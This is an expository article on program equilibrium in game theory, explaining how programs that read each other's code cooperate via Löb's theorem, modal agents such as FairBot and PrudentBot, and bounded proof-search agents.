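The method fails if one device can read the other's number and react to it, so Kalai and colleagues exclude devices that do. They also suggest a way to publish the number while keeping it hidden. Each player publishes a large integer that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can feasibly find out which, but the player who published it can prove it afterwards by revealing the factors.

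The gap between 3.125 and 5 arises because Tennenholtz considered only players who submit a definite program, not because devices replace programs. Fortnow (2008) points out in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* that Tennenholtz's programs could also achieve correlated play if players chose among them at random.

### Discounting for computation time

Fortnow lets players submit any Turing machine, including ones that never halt. If a player's program runs for t steps, the game multiplies that player's payoff by δ^t, where δ is slightly below 1, such as 1 − 10^−12. Payoffs in the base game are never negative, and a player whose program runs forever gets 0.

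In equilibrium, both programs compare texts and use a shared lottery if they match apart from the random numbers. If they don't match, the program runs its opponent, waits for the action, and picks the reply that is worst for the opponent. Tennenholtz's punisher has to settle on a mixture in advance, whereas Fortnow's knows the action it is punishing. Player 2 can therefore get no more by deviating than

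max_{a_2} min_{a_1} u_2(a_1, a_2),

which may be lower than the minimax value.

In Matching Pennies with payoffs of 2 for winning and 0 for losing, the minimax value is 1, but a deviator whose action the other program discovers gets 0. A split of about 1.5 and 0.5 is therefore an equilibrium. A deviating program that runs its opponent and does the opposite can defeat every program that always halts. Here the opponent also runs the deviator, so neither program halts and the deviating player gets 0.

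The theorem gives payoffs within any chosen margin of the target, provided δ is close enough to 1. It also requires that each player be able to get more than an instant choice guarantees. If one action always yields 1 and the player can never get more than 1, reading the other program only wastes time.

The game of naming the larger whole number has no ordinary equilibrium, but discounting also gives it one. In Fortnow's version, the winner gets 100, and a tie splits the money. Each player's equilibrium program outputs 1 if it faces the other player's equilibrium program. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and outputs a number one higher than the result. A player who switches to a different program either loses or runs forever, so both players keep their equilibrium programs and get almost 50 each after discounting.

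### Private information

In all these games both players know the payoffs. When players don't know them, the choice of a commitment can carry information. Kalai and colleagues describe a treasure that is equally likely to be in any of three places. Player 1 lives at the first place and Player 2 at the second, and each knows whether the treasure is where they live. They can't talk, and both must go to the right place to dig it up. Without commitments they succeed at most two thirds of the time.

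Each player can now choose between a stubborn device, which stays at home, and a flexible one. The flexible device goes to the other player's home if it faces a stubborn device, and to the third place if it faces a flexible one. If both players choose the stubborn device when the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one otherwise, they always meet at the treasure.

*Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) studies such games in general, with players who write contracts that refer to each other. A contract is a formula that takes the Gödel numbers of the other players' contracts and determines an action. These formulas can express more than programs. According to Fortnow, they are equivalent to functions that can consult a halting oracle, a halting oracle for programs that use the first oracle, and so on.

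Peters and Szentes prove a folk theorem for games in which everyone knows the payoffs, and unlike Fortnow's, it isn't limited to two players. They also find that when players have private information, the contracts generally support fewer outcomes than a central mechanism designer, someone who sets the rules for everyone, could support.

*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) considers players who commit after learning their private information. They can achieve exactly the feasible payoffs that give no player a reason to misrepresent that information or to refuse to take part after learning it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* also lets a player's commitment device disclose the player's private information if certain conditions are met. Its folk theorem gives conditions under which the outcome is efficient even given all the players' private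 information.

### A changed comment

The main objection to CliqueBot is that it is brittle. If one copy has an extra comment or space, or is stored in a different character encoding, the two texts no longer match. Both programs then defect and the players get 0 instead of 2, although neither program's instructions have changed. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) recall in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* that Howard had already noticed the problem with added spaces.

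Each variant of CliqueBot cooperates only with its own copies. Two CliqueBots are still an equilibrium, but players who write their programs separately may not reach it, because they have infinitely many equally good texts to choose from. The folk theorem adds a further set of texts for every division of the payoffs.

Kalai and colleagues see the same difficulty with contracts. A buyer and seller who each pick a contract from a large pile are unlikely to pick the same one, but they probably will if they can talk first, even though the talk isn't binding. The difficulty is therefore minor when programmers can send each other their code, but serious when they have never been in contact, which is more likely for software agents that meet on the internet.

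A player can instead submit a program with a list of acceptable opponents. The list is safe only if every program on it cooperates in return. Suppose player 1 submits a program that cooperates with copies of itself and with CliqueBot. This program isn't a copy of CliqueBot, so CliqueBot defects against it, and player 1 gets −1. The programs have to list each other, so the players must know the other programs' source code in advance. A finite list also leaves out every variant that nobody thought of.

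A program can recognize infinitely many variants of a text by using a rule, such as deleting comments and spaces from both texts before comparing them. Nakayama (2000), in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, considers rules that sort programs into families of kin, where a program can always work out whether two others are related. For such rules, Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that there are programs that recognize their kin and cooperate with them.

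Kin-recognizing programs can't recognize members of a different family of such programs, even though those work in the same way. They also can't decide in general whether an opponent is a kin-recognizing program. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program text, whether the program's input-output behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Any rule that a program can carry out will therefore reject some programs that behave like CliqueBot or accept some that don't.

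### Conditions on behavior

Van der Hoek and colleagues let a player's instructions refer directly to what the other players do, instead of comparing program texts. Each player has a condition for cooperating, written in a simple logical language. An outcome is coherent if each player cooperates in it exactly when that player's condition is true.

Treating conditions as interchangeable when they are true in the same outcomes removes the brittleness of comparing source code. For example, "cooperate if the other player cooperates" and "cooperate if the other player does not defect" are different texts, but they are true in the same outcomes. In a coherent outcome, a player with either condition never cooperates with a defector.

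However, the conditions may not determine what happens. Van der Hoek and colleagues give pairs of conditions for the Prisoner's Dilemma with anything from no coherent outcome to four:

| Player 1 cooperates exactly when | Player 2 cooperates exactly when | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 defects | none |
| (always) | player 1 cooperates | (C, C) |
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 cooperates | (C, C), (D, D) |
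| both cooperate | at least one cooperates | (C, C), (D, C), (D, D) |
| player 1 cooperates | player 2 cooperates | all four |

In the last row each condition refers only to the player's own action, so any action justifies itself.

Checking whether a given outcome is coherent is quick, but deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete. It is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The proof turns such a formula into a game. Each variable becomes a player who can coherently take either of two actions, and one further player has instructions that contradict themselves unless those actions make the formula true.

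If the players' decisions don't depend on each other in a circle, there is exactly one coherent outcome. Tit for tat avoids a circle because it refers only to earlier rounds. If both players use the rule "I cooperate if you do" in a single round, their decisions are circular, and (C, C) and (D, D) are both coherent. Coherence doesn't depend on payoffs, so it gives no reason to prefer (C, C). Without a way to select one outcome, the two programs have no definite payoffs, so whether they are an equilibrium is undefined. FairBot resolves the circle by cooperating only if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates.

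## Programs that search for proofs about each other

A FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

FairBot's proofs need a fixed set of axioms, usually Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, which cover addition, multiplication and induction. PA's sentences are about numbers, but a number can encode a program, a record of a program's run, or a proof. PA can therefore prove facts about programs, for example that CooperateBot outputs C when given FairBot's code.

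Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes two statements that are easy to confuse. "PA ⊢ φ" is a claim about PA, made from outside it, that a PA proof of the sentence φ exists. "□φ" is a sentence of arithmetic stating that some number encodes a PA proof of φ, so it can appear in PA's own proofs.

Three rules found by the logician Martin Löb connect them, with → for "implies":

1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
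2. PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

The first rule is that whenever PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence has a proof. The second is that if an implication and its premise both have proofs, so does the conclusion. The third is that PA itself proves the first rule.

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked what follows if a sentence is equivalent to its own provability. Löb's answer, three years later, was more general:

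If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

PA proves only true sentences, so □φ → φ is true for every φ. By Löb's theorem, however, PA proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* derives the theorem from the three rules. Assume that PA ⊢ □φ → φ. A technique similar to quining gives a sentence ψ for which PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), where ↔ means "exactly when". The proof then runs as follows:

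1. PA ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from the definition of ψ and rules 1 and 2.
2. PA ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by rule 2.
3. PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ, because □ψ implies □□ψ by rule 3.
4. PA ⊢ □ψ → φ, by the assumption.
5. PA ⊢ ψ, because ψ is equivalent to line 4.
6. PA ⊢ □ψ, by rule 1, and therefore PA ⊢ φ, by line 4.

Here ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and ¬ means "not". The sentence ¬□⊥ expresses that PA is consistent. It is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so by Löb's theorem, if PA proved it, PA would also prove ⊥. If PA is consistent, it therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

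### Two FairBots

Write FB(X) for the sentence "FairBot cooperates with X", and likewise for other programs. FairBot's definition is then

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

Vladimir Slepnev first proved, in an unpublished draft, that FairBot cooperates with itself. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, also give a proof for two FairBots with different source code. Let A be the sentence that the first cooperates with the second, and B the sentence that the second cooperates with the first. With ∧ for "and", the steps are:

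1. PA ⊢ □A → B and PA ⊢ □B → A, from the definitions of the two programs.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by combining these.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both sentences gives a proof of each.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

PA thus proves that both programs cooperate, so the proofs they search for exist and both do cooperate. The two implications in line 1 form the circle that made "I cooperate if you do" ambiguous. Löb's theorem resolves the ambiguity because each program responds to a proof of the other's action instead of the action itself.

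The argument above doesn't work for mutual defection, though that outcome looks just as consistent at first, since both programs would defect if there were no proof of A or of B. The argument would need PA to prove that if there is a proof that the first FairBot defects, then the second defects too. The second defects only if there is no proof that the first cooperates. A proof of defection rules out a proof of cooperation only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency. The asymmetry arises because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects if it doesn't. If a program instead defected exactly when there was a proof that its opponent defects, two copies would defect against each other, by the same argument.

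If PA proves only true sentences, FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so it cannot be exploited. Its opponent therefore never gets more than 2, and two FairBots form a program equilibrium. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use different axioms, as long as both proof systems contain a common system in which the argument works.

However, the axioms must be true. Suppose a version of FairBot uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and its opponent cooperates if PA is inconsistent and defects otherwise. FairBot's system has no contradictions, but it proves that the opponent will cooperate. FairBot therefore cooperates, while the opponent defects because PA is consistent.

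FairBot can't be an ordinary program, because before it defects it has to establish that none of infinitely many proofs shows that its opponent cooperates, which no algorithm can do in general. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, therefore let such programs consult an oracle that determines whether PA proves a given sentence. The oracle can answer correctly even about programs that consult it, because the lack of a proof that a program cooperates doesn't imply that it defects. DupocBot needs no oracle, because it only searches for proofs up to a fixed length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves that such programs also cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough, and Duclaux and colleagues have checked a version of this result by computer.

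### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, since PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates. FairBot's player gets 2 but would get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that exploits CooperateBot and still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. LaVictoire, one of the paper's authors, recalls that they found one only after Barasz and Herreshoff had written software to work out which programs cooperate with which.

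The program they found, PrudentBot, cooperates with X if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥, that PA is consistent. Similarly, PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. A sentence has a proof in PA+1 exactly when PA proves that it follows from ¬□⊥, so PrudentBot's definition is

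PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

The second condition excludes opponents that cooperate whatever program they face. It needs the stronger system because of what happens when FairBot plays DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could prove the opposite only if it were inconsistent. Hence

PA ⊢ FB(DB) ↔ □⊥.

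FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can't prove this, because doing so would amount to proving its own consistency, but PA+1 can. If PrudentBot looked for both proofs in PA, it would not find the second one for FairBot, so it would defect against FairBot. It would also defect against itself, because PB(DB) is also equivalent to □⊥.

With PA+1, the proof of cooperation is short. PA proves ¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB), so by the first of Löb's rules it proves that FairBot meets PrudentBot's second condition. Only the first condition remains:

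PA ⊢ PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB), and PA ⊢ FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB).

These are the same two implications as between two FairBots, so both programs cooperate. The same reasoning shows that PrudentBot cooperates with itself.

CooperateBot meets the first condition but not the second. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1 could prove the opposite only if it were inconsistent. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 3. It is also unexploitable, for the same reason as FairBot. The row player's payoffs among the four programs are:

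| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Against each of these opponents, no program in the table does better than PrudentBot.

### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a family that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about its opponent's actions, towards the agent itself and towards a fixed list of simpler modal agents. Formally, X is a modal agent if there are simpler modal agents Y_1, …, Y_n and a formula φ such that, for every opponent Z,

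PA ⊢ X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y_1), …, Z(Y_n)),

and every sentence about Z in φ is inside a □.

An agent whose formula mentions no other agents has rank 0. An agent of rank k may refer only to agents of lower rank, so every chain of references ends. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1 because it refers to DefectBot.

Modal agents respond only to behavior. If PA proves that two programs act identically towards every opponent, any modal agent treats them alike. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, since it defects against a copy of itself that differs only by an added comment.

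When two modal agents meet, each formula refers to the other's action, and it isn't obvious that these formulas fix an outcome. They always do, thanks to a theorem of provability logic, the logic of □, which logicians call GL after Gödel and Löb. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved the fixed-point theorem independently in 1975. Suppose every occurrence of p in a formula F(p) is inside a □. Then there is a formula H that doesn't contain p, with

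GL ⊢ H ↔ F(H),

and any other such formula is provably equivalent to H.

For two FairBots, A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, so A ↔ □□A. A tautology satisfies this equivalence because PA proves that the tautology is provable. The solution is unique, so A must be provable too, which gives a second proof that the FairBots cooperate. A game between two modal agents always has exactly one outcome, unlike a game between players in van der Hoek and colleagues' model.

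### Working out a match

One can calculate the outcome of a match without searching for proofs, by using a chain of "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every sentence is either true or false at each world. □φ is true at world n if φ is true at every lower world, and ¬, ∧ and → have their ordinary meanings at each world.

World 0 has no worlds below it, so every sentence of the form □φ is true there, even □⊥. Since ⊥ is false at every world, □⊥ is false from world 1 on. The sentence □□⊥ is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 on. The agents' formulas mention each other only inside boxes, so their actions at a world depend only on lower worlds, and one can compute them one world at a time, starting from world 0.

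| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot's action against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot's action against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot's action against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot's action against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

The first row is □⊥. To work out the match between PrudentBot and FairBot, we first evaluate ¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB), which comes from PrudentBot's second condition. This formula is true at world 0 because ¬□⊥ is false there, and true from world 1 on because FairBot defects against DefectBot. The second condition therefore holds at every world. Both agents cooperate at world 0, and at each later world each agent cooperates because the other cooperates at every lower world.

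Against CooperateBot, the corresponding sentence is ¬□⊥ → ¬CB(DB). It is true at world 0 but false at world 1, where ¬□⊥ is true and CooperateBot still cooperates with DefectBot. With a □ in front, the sentence is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 on, so PrudentBot cooperates at the first two worlds and defects at the rest.

The outcome of the match is the pair of actions the agents settle on. False sentences such as □⊥ and □□⊥ count as true at low worlds, but each becomes false higher up the chain. If an outcome holds from world n on, PA+n proves it. So PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA+2 proves that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

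The calculation always ends. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* points out that □φ can change at most once going up the chain, from true to false. If no boxed sentence changes from one world to the next, none will change later. So with b boxed sentences, including those needed for matches against simpler agents, every action is final by world b.

Arbital's *Modal combat* pairs FairBot with a contrarian agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. On the chain, FairBot plays C, D, D, D and the contrarian plays D, D, C, C. The contrarian ends up cooperating and gets −1, while FairBot gets 3. The contrarian's cooperation depends on PA being consistent, so PA can't prove it, and FairBot defects.

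### Why PrudentBot refers to another program

PrudentBot's test against DefectBot lets it achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that no rank-0 agent can do both.

Let X be such an agent, with formula φ. FairBot cooperates only if there is a proof that X does, so PA ⊢ X(FB). By Löb's first rule, PA ⊢ □X(FB). Writing ⊤ for a sentence that is always true, X's actions are

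X(CB) ↔ φ(⊤), and X(FB) ↔ φ(FB(X)) ↔ φ(□X(FB)).

PA proves □X(FB), so it also proves that □X(FB) is equivalent to ⊤. FairBot and CooperateBot therefore both provably cooperate with X, and an agent that considers only how its opponent treats it can't tell them apart. Since PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

The theorem requires the cooperation to be mutual. The contrarian has rank 0, cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot, but FairBot exploits it.

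### Obstacles to a best modal agent

An opponent can respond to any feature of a program's code, so no program does best against every opponent. For any program X, another program cooperates with everything except X. Barasz and colleagues asked whether PrudentBot might at least be the best modal agent, and found three obstacles.

TrollBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. To benefit from TrollBot's cooperation, an agent has to cooperate with DefectBot and get −1 instead of the 0 it would get by defecting, so no agent can do as well as possible against both. More generally, whenever two modal agents act differently towards some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

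Arbital's claim that PrudentBot "dominates" FairBot holds only for a limited set of opponents, such as those in the payoff table. One counterexample is an agent that cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. This agent and FairBot cooperate with each other, so FairBot gets 2, but the agent and PrudentBot both defect, so PrudentBot gets 0.

JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. It contains FairBot's code and doesn't refer to its own, but it acts exactly as FairBot does towards every opponent. A program that compares source code can exploit JustBot by cooperating only with the exact text of FairBot. JustBot cooperates with this program, which defects and gets 3. A modal agent can't do this because it must treat JustBot and FairBot alike, so it would also have to defect against FairBot.

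The last obstacle is a series of agents called WaitFairBot_K, one for each whole number K. Write □^K⊥ for ⊥ with K boxes in front. The definition is

W_K(X) ↔ ¬□^(K+1)⊥ ∧ □(¬□^K⊥ → X(W_K)).

The second part requires PA+K to prove that X cooperates. The first part is true, but it makes the agent's cooperation harder to prove because, on the chain, W_K defects against everything up to and including world K.

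Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with W_K once K is large enough. Suppose the agent defects against DefectBot at every world from n on, and let K be larger than n. W_K is indistinguishable from DefectBot up to world K, so the agent defects against W_K at world K. This violates the second part of W_K's definition at every higher world, so W_K never cooperates with the agent.

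For any K, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) cooperates with W_K and still defects against DefectBot. But each modal agent uses a fixed formula, so it always fails to do both for some larger K.

Barasz and colleagues didn't expect TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally, and considered PrudentBot good enough for the modal agents one is likely to meet. They left open whether some useful definition of "best" avoids all three obstacles. A later commenter on Arbital's page doubted that any deeply useful definition exists.

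### Whether to exploit CooperateBot

PrudentBot's main advantage over FairBot is that it defects against CooperateBot. Some readers may see FairBot's cooperation as a virtue, since CooperateBot has done nothing to deserve defection. Barasz and colleagues reply with the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. Going out would help the virus spread, while staying home would protect other people. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot, and nobody feels obliged to help the virus spread because it stayed mild.

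LaVictoire argues that any natural process that doesn't predict a player's actions can count as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. For example, a player shouldn't make concessions to a rock because it didn't fall on the player. If the player cares about the other party's welfare, the payoffs should already reflect that, and the game may then no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The strongest reply in the comments on LaVictoire's announcement is about payoffs rather than fairness. It describes a series of opponents, starting with CooperateBot at level 0. The opponent at level N runs the other player's program against the opponent at level N − 1 and copies what that program does. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so the level-1 opponent defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot defects in return, which makes the level-2 opponent defect, and so on. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so FairBot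 and its opponent both cooperate at every level.

Suppose the opponent is CooperateBot with probability p and otherwise comes from a higher level. FairBot always gets 2, while PrudentBot gets 3p on average, so PrudentBot is better only if p is above 2/3. A program that exploits CooperateBot could restore cooperation at higher levels only by cooperating once with an opponent that defects, which no unexploitable program can do.

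Defecting against CooperateBot yields a higher payoff in a single match. Whether a player should submit a program that does this depends on how many other opponents base their actions on how the program treats CooperateBot. Opponents that read code can do so, unlike the virus and the rocks.

### Beyond the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma

Barasz and colleagues also left open how modal agents would fare in other games. A coordination game such as the Battle of the Sexes has several outcomes the players could agree on, and the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot don't help to choose among them. Replacing proofs with probabilities would allow mixed strategies, but the players would then have to bargain over which mixture to use. With more than two players, coalitions can form.

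*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* answers some of these questions. In Matching Pennies, modal agents have no equilibrium, even if the players choose their agents at random. Against any finite set of opposing agents, a player can use a single agent that beats them all. At each world, this agent plays the winning reply to the opponent's action at the world below. Every modal agent's action eventually settles, so from some world on this reply wins against every agent in the set. The agent can stop updating its reply at that point, so it can be written as a modal agent. The rest of the argument is the same as for Vartiainen's automata. Allowing the agents themselves to randomize restores the equilibrium in which both play heads half the time.

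Another example changes the Prisoner's Dilemma so that a player who exploits the other gets 10 and the exploited player gets 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and mutual defection gives each 1. Players who randomize independently between cooperating and defecting can get at most about 3.29 each. They can do better if each instead tosses a coin to choose between two modal agents, designed so that exactly one agent exploits the other in every pairing. Player 1's agents differ in what they do at world 0, and player 2's agents respond to that difference. Each player exploits the other half the time and has an expected payoff of 5.

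These four agents don't form an equilibrium, since DefectBot exploits both of player 1's agents. An equilibrium with the same payoffs exists, but the players must choose among infinitely many agents, with no upper limit on their rank. With such a limit, neither player can get more than 2 in equilibrium when the agents don't randomize.

Coalitions are a problem even for agents that can randomize. Suppose three pirates each propose a division of ten gold coins, and a division takes effect if at least two propose it. Whatever they agree on, two of them can gain by proposing to split the third's share between themselves. Reading each other's code doesn't prevent this, because the two can change their programs together.

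## Proof search with a length limit

DupocBot(k) is FairBot with a limit on its search. It goes through every text of at most k characters and checks whether any is a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. There are finitely many texts of that length or less, so DupocBot always halts.

The limit counts characters because a single line of a proof can be arbitrarily long. A low limit rules out proofs of even obvious facts. For example, DupocBot(10) defects against CooperateBot because ten characters aren't enough to prove anything about it. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough to prove what a program as simple as DefectBot does.

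Whatever its limit, DupocBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot.

### Why two DupocBots seem bound to defect

If both players submit DupocBot(k), both programs cooperate when k is large enough. Most people don't expect this, because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. That proof apparently has to show that the other program's search succeeds, so it has to contain the proof which that search finds, and so on, and no finite proof could contain all of this. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% wrongly predicted that the searches would fail and both programs would defect.

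The prediction is wrong because a proof does not have to contain the proofs it refers to. The sentence "there is a proof of at most k characters" only has to include the number k, which takes about log₂ k binary digits, or 40 digits for k = 10^12.

### Löb's theorem for short proofs

Write □_n φ for the sentence that φ has a proof of at most n characters. Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, gives the published version of a theorem that first appeared in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. It concerns a formula p(k) about a number k, and a computable function f. Suppose that for some k_1

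⊢ for all k > k_1, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

Then there is a k_2 such that

⊢ for all k > k_2, p(k).

If the proof system can prove that p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then the system can prove that p(k) is true for every sufficiently large k.

The proof system must be able to express every computable function, write the number k in about log k characters, and introduce abbreviations. Let E(n) be the number of characters the system needs to verify a proof of n characters. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed every fixed multiple of E(c log k). If E(n) is proportional to n, as Critch and colleagues assume, f only has to outgrow every multiple of log k.

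For two DupocBots, let p(k) be the sentence "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)", and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot's search finds it and DupocBot cooperates. The proof system can prove this from DupocBot's code, so the theorem's assumption holds, and p(k) is provable for all k above some k_2. The proof of this general statement has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters. For large k, the resulting proof of p(k) fits within the limit, so both programs find it and cooperate.

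The theorem's proof follows that of Löb's theorem while keeping track of proof lengths. Let f(k) = k and g(k) = (log₂ k)², which grows faster than log k but far more slowly than k.

1. Self-reference gives a formula ψ(k) for which ⊢ ψ(k) ↔ (□_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k)), for all k.
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. With about log k more characters, line 1 turns it into a proof of □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k).
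3. The system can verify the proof of ψ(k), so □_g(k) ψ(k) has a proof of at most E(g(k)) characters.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give a proof of p(k). For large k it has fewer than k characters, so □_k p(k) is true.
5. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is then true as well.
6. Lines 2 to 5 establish □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k) for all large k. By line 1, this is equivalent to ψ(k), so the system has a single proof that ψ(k) is true for all large k.
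7. Applying that proof to a particular k adds about log k characters, so for large k it is shorter than g(k). Hence □_g(k) ψ(k) is true, and by line 6 so is p(k).

The players' programs matter only in line 5, which uses the assumption that a proof of cooperation leads to cooperation. No line requires running a search or writing out its steps.

Trying texts in alphabetical order is too slow in practice, because with 100 possible characters there are 100^k texts of length k. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order, so a program can try promising proofs first. Critch and colleagues point out that two DupocBots that start with the proof of their own cooperation would finish in a fraction of a second. DupocBot still has to try every text before it defects, though.

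As with FairBots, the two programs don't have to be identical. Critch also proves that two programs cooperate if each does so whenever it can find a short enough proof that the other cooperates. They can have different limits, m and n, as long as both are large. But a proof about a program with limit n has to mention n, which takes about log n characters, and that could be more than m. Each program's limit therefore increases with the length of its opponent's code. If the system can verify proofs in proportion to their length, an extra 7ℓ² characters is enough for an opponent with ℓ characters of code.

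Critch and colleagues also describe a version of DupocBot that doesn't require certainty. It looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least 1/2, the probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9, these values are 0.8 and 0.81.

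### Cooperating unless there is a proof of defection

CupodBot(k), for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses DupocBot's rule. It defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. It never defects against a cooperator, because it defects only after proving that the opponent does too. DupocBot does defect against any cooperator whose code is too complicated for it to analyse.

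Two CupodBots defect against each other for large k, even though CupodBot seems friendlier. Let p(k) be the sentence "CupodBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, CupodBot finds it and defects. This is again the assumption of the bounded Löb theorem, so p(k) is true for all large k. In both matches, the programs take the action that requires a proof instead of their default action.

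Critch and colleagues argue that two companies may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict betrayal. If each would defect if it predicted that the other would, opening their records could make that prediction self-fulfilling. The researchers suggest that such companies adopt a policy, before opening their records, of cooperating once they can tell that the other will. Besides openness, the theorem requires each side to be able to represent the other's reasoning and the resources that reasoning takes.

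### Proving a conditional

DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates. CIMCIC(k), for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", looks for a proof of a weaker statement: "If CIMCIC(k) cooperates with the opponent, the opponent cooperates with CIMCIC(k)." It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters, and otherwise defects. It is unexploitable because whenever it cooperates, this statement and its "if" part are both true, so the opponent cooperates too.

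Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other for large k, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Any proof that both cooperate becomes a proof of the conditional with a few extra lines. So if a proof of at most k/2 characters shows that both cooperate, each program finds a proof of the conditional and cooperates. The bounded Löb theorem with f(k) = k/2 then shows that they cooperate. The same argument shows that CIMCIC and DupocBot cooperate with each other.

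In logic, a conditional is also true whenever its first half is false. This is harmless for CIMCIC, since a proof that CIMCIC defects would make it cooperate, which is impossible if the axioms prove only true sentences. It matters for DIMCID(k), another program by Critch and colleagues, which defects if it can prove "If DIMCID(k) cooperates, the opponent defects." They set its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer.

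Duclaux and colleagues prove that this answer is wrong for large k. Let p be the sentence that DIMCID defects and q the sentence that its opponent defects. DIMCID searches for a proof of ¬p → q, which is equivalent to "p or q". A proof of p needs only a little more to become a proof of "p or q", so if p has a proof somewhat shorter than k, DIMCID defects and p is true. By the bounded Löb theorem, p is therefore true for all large k, whatever the opponent does. DIMCID was meant to defect only against exploiters, but for large k it always defects, as DefectBot does. The result also settles how DupocBot and DIMCID play against each other, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Both defect, because DupocBot can't prove that a defector cooperates.

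### Swapping C and D

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k) while CupodBot cooperates. The bounded Löb theorem doesn't help here because a proof that CupodBot cooperates would make DupocBot cooperate, but wouldn't give CupodBot a proof that would change its action.

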